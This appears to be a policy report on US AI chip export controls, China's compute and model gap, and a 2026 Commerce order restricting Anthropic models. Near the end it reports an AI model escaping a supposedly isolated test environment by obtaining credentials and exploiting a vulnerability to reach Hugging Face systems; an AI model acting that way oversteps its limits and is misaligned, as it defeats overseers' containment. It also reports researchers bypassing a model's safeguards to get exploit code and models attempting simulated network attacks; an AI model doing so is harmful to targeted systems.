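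Replies take longer in practice than the formula predicts, because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delays. Delay can only make a chip look farther away, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away. A reply after 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, or from Johor on a busy network. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, but a chip with a permanently poor connection might never pass.

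The server also has to be close enough for the limit to be useful. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from the Chinese border. A server in Hanoi would need a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip there is not in China, or less than a millisecond if the signal might travel over radio links.

### What location can't show

The reply doesn't show who is using the chip or what they are running on it, so a chip in Johor passes the location test even if everyone using it is in Beijing. Checking users or workloads would require different mechanisms.

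A chip may also fail to respond because it is in China, broken or not plugged in. The test would show that Megaspeed's 50,000 unaccounted-for chips weren't responding, but not where they were. That would still be an improvement, since BIS would know within days which chips to ask about and who bought them. Dummy servers would fail the test too, because a replica has no key to sign a response with.

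The method also depends on the key staying secret. Someone who extracted it could answer from Singapore on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. Doing this to thousands of chips, each with its own key, would be much harder than relabeling a crate, but the Chinese government has the resources to try. Ansari argues that hardware checks on AI should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, because preventing it entirely isn't realistic.

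### Nvidia's software and the objections

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip is in, partly by timing the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips and presents it mainly as a way for data center operators to monitor their equipment. Customers can choose whether to install it, so a smuggler would leave it off, though an honest operator can use it to reassure a supplier.

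The industry has been less positive about compulsory checks. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia already sells chips with signing keys and has written location software, so it would be surprising if it couldn't combine them.

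The security objections are more serious. Any software that answers outside messages gives attackers something to probe, and a central record of where the world's AI chips are would be valuable to thieves and spies. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should not have kill switches or backdoors because hackers would find them. That is a strong argument against a remote off switch. It applies much less to a chip that can only sign a number, since an attacker who took over the server would learn how far away some chips are but couldn't turn them off.

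China treats tracking and backdoors as one issue. When its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the H20, it cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Beijing has its own reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, but foreign customers who aren't smuggling anything might also dislike a chip that reports its location to an American company. Nvidia could lose some sales to these customers if tracking became compulsory, particularly once another country offers a comparable chip without it.

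### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some kind of check compulsory. The version first introduced in the US Congress in 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

The revised bill is more flexible and would take effect more slowly. Its Republican sponsor, Huizenga, offered this version for the House defense bill in June (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The Commerce Department would study the options and report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. After that, any covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country would need a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether the chip has been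 illegally diverted.

The mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. The department could accept:

- regular audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- regular statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that the department considers reliable, that it still controls all its chips;
- location checks that time a chip's replies to trusted servers.

Officials could require different mechanisms in different regions. For example, they might accept a signed statement from Microsoft in Germany but require location checks for a new cloud company in Malaysia. They could also keep a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it, and require companies to report chips that fail a check. In return, the department could recommend looser export rules for chips that have these mechanisms.

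The June text doesn't direct the department to require kill switches, features that disable a chip outside an approved area, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. This answers much of Reber's objection and leaves the department to rely on keys and security features that chips already have. The department could waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and evidence that foreign chips outside the rules had become a serious problem.

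Much depends on which mechanism the department chooses. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who says she has no legal background, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones. This matters because a company that knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, as prosecutors say happened with the dummy servers, whereas location checks can run at any hour without warning.

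The bill also leaves out chips inside the United States. A smuggler could pose as an American customer, buy chips without the mechanism and ship them abroad illegally, unless manufacturers include it in every chip they sell. Doing so would probably be simpler for Nvidia than making two versions, but the June text doesn't require it.

The House's final defense bill includes the Chip Security Act, though the details may differ from the June text. If the bill becomes law in late December with the June deadlines, the final rule will be due at the end of 2027. Under the June text, officials could try to verify the location of chips exported before then, but those chips wouldn't need a mechanism until someone moved or resold them.

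## What the controls have done to AI development in China

China has far less computing power than the United States, and the chips it makes are years behind Nvidia's. But its best models trail the best American ones by less than a year. People who judge the controls by chips therefore tend to call them a success, while those who judge them by models often call them a failure.

### How much computing power China has

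Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI calculated these shares from customs records and domestic production data. China's share includes chips it makes itself but excludes chips its companies rent abroad, because the figures count chips by location.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner, so it attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. Its figures for China leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI also lists individual computing clusters, but the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the list's Chinese entries as a lower bound because they include only verified systems and little is public about the rest.

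ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, tries to include everything Chinese companies can use:

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
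| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Without the rented chips, the share is 9%, close to Epoch AI's figure.

Company filings and reports provide most of the evidence for legal purchases and Chinese production. To estimate rentals, ChinaTalk added up known projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered ones. It asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers, and none would say. King (2026) estimates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could raise China's total by more than 60%.

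A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese developers need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is reassuring, but ChinaTalk claims only to be within an order of magnitude. It also doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over such long distances causes delays. This seems too pessimistic, since a developer can run the whole job inside one foreign data center.

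ChinaTalk's total is in H100-equivalents, which measure only arithmetic speed, so it counts the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally as only 224,000. By memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text, the same chips would equal about 1.8 million H100s. The total therefore understates China's capacity to generate text.

China is short of very large AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

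### What Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading AI chip designer, and its output is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion.

Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to sell 5.9 million in 2026, so Huawei is gaining on it in units. But Nvidia's chips are much more powerful. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, which makes Huawei's output just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. Still, Huawei's output in 2026 alone would almost match the combined computing power that ChinaTalk counted for all the AI chips Chinese companies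 had ever made.

Huawei's best chip this year, the Ascend 950DT, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which began shipping in 2022. One reason is that SMIC can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million.

Huawei could compensate with larger dies, but larger dies are more likely to contain a flaw. In a simple model, the share of working dies is e^(−flaws per unit area × area). If a process leaves 0.2 flaws per square centimeter, about 26% of 665-square-millimeter dies would work, compared with 45% of 400-square-millimeter dies. Huawei shrank its dies by roughly this much between the 910C and the 950, probably because it was moving from TSMC's dies to SMIC's.

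SMIC seems able to make enough dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts its advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and its baseline forecast for Ascend chips needs at most 20,000. High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 production by the memory each chip uses:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 |
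| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese memory alone, it could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Measured by memory bandwidth, the share would be about 3%.

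These forecasts depend on how fast CXMT, China's main memory maker, can expand. Epoch AI also tested an optimistic case for 2030, in which China can make 18 times as much of this memory as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than Nvidia's expected output for 2026. Huawei could do better by continuing to use slower memory or by linking thousands of chips into one system, where Epoch AI thinks it competes best.

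### How far behind the models are

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model whose release briefly sent US stock prices down. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that R1 and the earlier V3 relied on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. R1's success is therefore weak evidence of how the stricter limits that followed have affected Chinese AI development.

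Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of AI models' ability. American models have ranked first on that index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, got a similar result for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields, including two whose questions aren't public. It then used a method from school testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

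Chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate every model's ability and every task's difficulty together. V4 scored 800 on this scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 solves half the time. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

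The benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report made V4 look comparable to American models only two months old. V4 trailed American models most on tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. On CAISI's private software test, for example, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. But DeepSeek's technical paper put V4 three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

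Some analysts report the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). By October, the state-run newspaper China Daily was reporting a gap of about 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026)). Such figures are hard to interpret when models are close to the maximum score. On one science test in CAISI's set, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, a six-point gap, but V4 got two and a half times as many questions wrong.

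Chinese models have improved quickly at cyberattacks but still trail the leading models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights are published, so anyone can run it) that Z.AI released in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warned that this didn't show whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that two American models had made in April.

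Kimi K3 was the next test. Moonshot released it on July 16, and a week later the British and American institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for exploiting known software flaws | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Full control of the target program, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
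| Steps completed in a 32-step network attack, on average | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the network attack. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it access.

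The assessment was preliminary and covered only cyber skills. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers ran only a few evaluations. Its overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark about one piece of browser software. The simulated network had no defenders. The American models ran with their safeguards off, so the comparison measured their full ability rather than what the public can use.

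The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain the poor cyber results. This is plausible because American companies restrict how much their public models help with hacking, so a developer training on those models' answers would get few examples of serious attacks.

The gap may be widening again. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months, citing the chip controls and the American crackdown on distillation.

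### What Chinese developers say

Since DeepSeek's founder complained about the US ban in 2024, Chinese developers have kept saying they need more chips. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had less knowledge of the world than the best closed models because it was trained with less computing power. A month later Justin Lin, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

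In 2025 a Huawei executive said that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells chips, and its customers have had mixed results with them. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

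DeepSeek optimized V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that it used them for some of the training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" covers several stages, and that Huawei didn't specify which one used its chips. The initial stage, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, is the most expensive. Fine-tuning a finished model on Huawei's chips would be a much smaller achievement than using them for that initial stage.

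### Turning a compute gap into a time gap

A ratio between two countries' computing power can be converted into a lag:

Lag in years = ln(ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

Epoch AI's shares of 72% and 10% give a ratio of 7.2. In Epoch AI's *AI chips*, total computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. If the US total grew at that rate throughout, then a year ago it was 2.8 times what China has today, and two years ago it was 1.1 times. The formula gives the exact answer:

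ln(7.2) ÷ ln(2.6) ≈ 2.1 years

The result depends on the comparison. For ChinaTalk's count, the table below counts all computing power that Chinese companies don't have as American, which somewhat overstates the American share. The last two rows use a growth factor of 2.5, the recent pace for chips sold each quarter.

| Comparison | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the US and in China (Epoch AI) | 7.2 | 2.1 years |
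| Chips available to others and to China (ChinaTalk, middle estimate) | 6.1 | 1.9 years |
| The same, with the highest estimate for China | 3.2 | 1.2 years |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 | 2.9 years |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's 2026 output | 26 | 3.6 years |

The formula probably overstates the longer lags, because it assumes slower growth than there was in 2023. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions to the world's computing power were growing about sixfold a year at that time.

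Even the shortest lag in the table is much longer than the seven or eight months by which Chinese models trail. At 2.6-fold growth, an eight-month lag would mean the United States had only 1.9 times as much computing power as China. Most of the difference between the table's lags and the actual one probably comes from things the formula leaves out.

Efficiency gains are the easiest factor to add to this estimate. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year, and Chinese developers learn them immediately, useful computing power grows by a factor of 2.6 × 3 = 7.8 a year. The lag for a ratio of 7.2 then falls to just under a year. It would be longer if Chinese developers learned the methods late.

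Distillation shortens the lag further. A developer that relies on it can get close to the leader but would struggle to overtake them, and needs continued access to the leader's model.

Serving users can lengthen or shorten the lag, because chips that answer requests aren't available for training. If Chinese companies used 80% of their chips to serve users and American companies used 60%, the ratio for everything else would double to 14.4 and the lag would grow to 2.8 years. If the Chinese share were 50% and the American share 70%, the lag would shrink to 1.5 years. Neither side publishes its share. Lin's complaint suggests that serving takes a large share at Alibaba, but American companies have far more paying customers.

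National totals are also a poor guide to how much computing power the best-equipped developer has. A country with a seventh of the computing power could still train a leading model if it concentrated enough of its chips at one company.

### How much of the gap the controls caused

China would probably have had less computing power than the United States even without controls. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. That gives them less reason to buy as many chips as American companies do. But companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance have other income, and Chinese companies reportedly ordered two million H200s, which would have raised ChinaTalk's total by 70%. Beijing and Washington both kept most of those chips out, so the controls weren't the only cause of the shortage in 2026.

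Many of the controls' effects came late. Chinese companies bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before BIS changed its first test, and chips can stay in use for years. Huawei built much of its 2025 output from TSMC dies and South Korean memory that it had stockpiled or obtained illegally, so Ascend production that year showed little effect from the controls on memory and chipmaking tools. The effect should be much clearer from 2027, if Epoch AI is right that the stockpiles run out this year.

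Leaks also make it harder to see what stricter rules would have done. Smuggled and rented chips make up 52% of ChinaTalk's total. If China had only its legal purchases and its own chips, it would have about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and the lag in the table would be 2.7 years instead of 1.9. By this estimate, the leaks shortened Chinese developers' lag by roughly ten months.

Nobody can observe a China without the controls, and countries that the United States never restricted, such as Japan and France, differ from China in too many other ways to be a good comparison. The evidence that the controls reduced China's computing power is still strong, because Chinese companies paid smugglers a premium and rented chips abroad when they would rather have bought them openly. The effect on models is harder to measure. DeepSeek's own explanation for V3.2's weaknesses is evidence of an effect, but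 a seven-month gap could also reflect differences in talent, data or money.

The controls have probably both helped and hurt China's chip industry. They gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but denied it the tools and memory to serve them well. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will still prefer Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

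### Did scarcity help?

Some observers think the controls made Chinese developers more inventive. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the changes in chip supply to more efficient training techniques, cheaper inference and the recent boom in open releases. DeepSeek's models are cheap to use. CAISI found that V4 cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. On AISI's simulated network attack, a full-length run cost an estimated $1.19 with V4 and about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which got further. However, low prices can reflect thin profit margins as well as efficiency.

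Jin and colleagues looked for a link between the controls and open release by counting how often programmers "forked" software projects related to language models, or made their own copies to work on. Around major US policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China, or one extra fork every seven weeks, and by 0.012 for American ones. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted toward subjects such as compressing models and running them on small devices.

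Jin and colleagues call this an association, and the evidence doesn't establish causation. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the 2022 rule, and interest in language models would have surged in China anyway. China's government had also promoted open-source software before the rule. A shortage of chips gives a company a reason to publish its model's weights, since others can then run the model on their own hardware. But a newcomer might also publish them just to get noticed.

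The reply to the efficiency argument is that developers with more chips can use efficient methods too, and can run more experiments to find them. Suppose the shortage led a Chinese developer to a method it would never have found otherwise, and the method doubles the work each chip does. If the developer would have had three times as many chips without the shortage, it is still worse off. And once it publishes the method, American developers can apply it to a much larger supply of chips.

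This reply seems right about the overall effect. Chinese developers act as if they believe it, since they have gone abroad for Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek planned to fix V3.2's gaps in knowledge with more computing power. Scarcity may still have given them useful habits, which would become more valuable if Chinese chip production caught up, because developers could then apply them with more chips.

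### What American companies lost

Nvidia's largest visible loss came from the H20. Geopolitechs reports that H20 sales fell by $4 billion between the spring and summer quarters of 2025, and that Nvidia sold none to China in the summer quarter. But other customers almost made up for the lost Chinese sales within three months. Nvidia's revenue from data-center computing fell by only 1% over the same period, to $33.8 billion, which was 50% higher than a year earlier.

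Smaller suppliers may have fared worse. Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, studied American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to US export controls. Together, these suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock market value. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell afterwards, and they didn't replace the lost business with new customers at home or in friendly countries. The study covers controls on many technologies, so AI chips account for only part of these losses.

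The effect on research is less certain. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, projected in 2025 that American chipmakers would cut research spending by about a quarter if they lost all their sales to China. That scenario is much harsher than the actual controls, which still allow sales of most ordinary chips. The projection also assumes that research spending follows revenue, which is more likely to be true of toolmakers and smaller chip companies than of Nvidia.

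## Whether existing law allows export controls for safety reasons

The chip controls were written to hold back China and a few other countries. To use the same licenses to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI, regardless of who built the AI, the government would need a basis in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which authorizes the controls. The act's statement of policy doesn't mention AI, but its broad terms easily cover some AI dangers and cover others only if read loosely.

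### What Congress said export controls are for

The statement of policy in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*) allows two main kinds of restriction. Officials can restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential and harm US national security. They can also restrict exports when necessary to "further significantly the foreign policy of the United States" or to meet its declared international obligations.

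Congress then listed more specific purposes. Officials can restrict exports of items for use in weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, deliberate attacks on critical infrastructure or military programs that pose a threat. They can also use export controls to preserve US military superiority and protect human rights.

Congress named both terrorism and weapons of mass destruction in ECRA's purposes, so under a plain reading, BIS could cite the danger that terrorists would use an AI model to design a deadly virus. Congress didn't limit these purposes to adversaries, so the developer wouldn't have to be in a hostile country. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2026) treats commercial AI as a dual-use technology that ECRA covers, partly because it can improve weapons systems.

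Accidents are harder to fit into Congress's list. Suppose a careless company in Norway trains a model on American chips, and the model escapes the company's control and shuts down power grids. The list covers disruption of critical infrastructure, but only by activities undertaken "specifically to cause" it, and nobody at the company intended the disruption. Most of the list is similarly hard to apply to accidents because it describes people who use technology to do harm.

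BIS would have to rely on the general terms. The statement doesn't define "national security", but an AI system that could disable power grids would threaten it in the ordinary sense of the term. Foreign policy is probably the better ground, since a president could declare preventing such accidents a US aim. If the United States joined an agreement to limit dangerous AI, BIS could also cite the country's international obligations. Congress also required the export control system to be flexible enough to address "new threats in the future".

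However, Congress also found that national security requires American leadership in science and technology, and that American companies must be competitive in global markets. Officials must keep evaluating how controls affect that leadership and "avoid negatively affecting" it. BIS can defend blocking chip sales to China by arguing that the US must give up those sales to stay ahead of a rival, but it would have more trouble using that argument to block sales to Norway.

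Congress added that officials may use ECRA only to further "all of the objectives" in the statement. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every control, since one objective is to help NATO forces work together, which a chip license doesn't do. A more workable reading is that officials must weigh all the objectives. On that reading, a narrow safety control on very large chip purchases could be lawful, but a control meant to slow AI development everywhere, including in the United States, would be much harder to defend.

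### How close the Diffusion Framework came

BIS's reasons for the January 2025 Diffusion Framework were much closer to safety than its 2022 reasons, which were about China's military, weapons and surveillance. BIS cited US intelligence and homeland security assessments that AI could help people without expertise develop weapons of mass destruction. For example, a model trained on biological or chemical data could give them laboratory protocols and help them troubleshoot. Small groups as well as governments could pose this danger.

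BIS also quoted President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum, which warned that AI could cause harm "even without malicious intent" if it lacked sufficient protections. By quoting this warning, BIS moved towards treating accidents as a reason for chip controls.

The agency also hoped to gain time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and for people to develop safety mitigations, before the best weights and the largest chip clusters spread around the world. For instance, if a new American model was good at designing viruses, its developer might have months to find a fix before companies in many other countries could train a similar one.

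But the Framework didn't require anyone to use that time. American developers didn't have to test their models or delay releases under it, and it didn't limit what they could train in the United States. Companies from the 18 partner economies could keep buying chips without a license. The security conditions for other large buyers were meant to prevent theft, diversion and misuse by others, so a company could meet them just as easily if it was careless about the safety of its own models.

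The Framework also left out published weights and the use of models over the internet. These were large omissions for a rule concerned with terrorists. A developer can't recall published weights, and anyone who runs them can try to remove the model's safeguards. BIS said it wanted to address only "the starkest risks" at the frontier and leave most AI trade alone.

The legal argument was more conventional than the list of dangers. BIS cited ECRA's clauses on foreign military potential, on core technologies that could threaten national security, and on American leadership. It used the leadership clause partly to justify leniency, because American developers might need large clusters abroad. The administration abandoned the Framework before companies had to comply, so no court had a real occasion to decide whether ECRA authorizes a control based on the risk of accidents.

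### Eighteen days in June

The government aimed its next attempt directly at AI models. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

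On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign person in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

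Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, with which BIS can tell a single company, in private, that it needs a license from now on. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.
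- Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including through interim measures.

The stated reason matched the first of these. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the emerging-technology power.

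The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later reported that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, but the finding was specific and others could check it.

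Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that on June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

He withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 became available again on July 1. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

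### The objections to the order

In a June 18 letter to Lutnick, four House members, two from each party, asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, and what would persuade him to lift the controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies.

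According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said at a hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, because "is informed" letters don't need the sign-off that license decisions do.

That may be true of these letters in general, but it doesn't settle the matter for emerging technologies. Section 4817 (text on LegalFix) lets the department control technology that the government has already "identified" under an earlier part of the section. To identify a technology, the government must hold a notice and comment period, as the text on FindLaw shows, and consider how controls would affect development in the United States. Congress did mention individual notices to companies, but as a way to control a technology already identified. It's hard to see how a letter sent three days after a product launch could also have served as the identification.

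The order was also much broader than its justification. The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to a hospital in Canada and a ministry in Japan. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but says that a worldwide requirement on that basis has no precedent.

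An even more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export. BIS had said since 2009 that remote access to software isn't an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable 5 a prompt gets an answer but never sees its weights, architecture or source code. In 2016 BIS wrote that potential access to technology doesn't count as a "release" of it.

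The government's best reply is that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because it makes distillation possible. The essay argues that this possibility shouldn't be enough to make access an export, since a similar possibility isn't enough for ordinary software. The EAR don't treat showing object code, the form of a program that computers run, to a foreign person as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

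Rozenshtein finds a narrower theory more plausible. The EAR define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions the model produces for building certain hacking tools might qualify. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which the two sides disputed.

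Critics also suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out. The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. That same month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without any public order. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools" at its disposal if they didn't follow the president's voluntary process for sharing models before release. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the result de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only.

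*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. A government that has lost a model it used to defend its networks has less reason to trust Washington with more such decisions. This matters for any later safety rule because Congress stated in ECRA that multilateral controls work best.

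### A fast power aimed at foreign users

The Commerce Department's June order took two of the world's most capable models offline within hours, without a published rule, a hearing or a new law. Acting that quickly could save lives if a company released a model that gave people real help with biological weapons.

However, Americans lost access under the order only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A company that verified its customers' nationality could comply with a similar order and keep serving Americans, including any who wanted to do harm.

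The reason for the order was foreign misuse. Lutnick didn't claim that Fable 5 might act against its users' wishes or escape Anthropic's control. Still, during the negotiations Anthropic agreed to give government evaluators earlier access to new models and to work with them on tests, which would also help against those dangers. It made those promises under pressure from a regulator with no published standard, so nobody can say what another company would have to promise.

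An incident the following month better illustrated the danger from a model itself. OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An export license requirement could have kept OpenAI's foreign employees from accessing the models, but it wouldn't have stopped Americans from running the same test.

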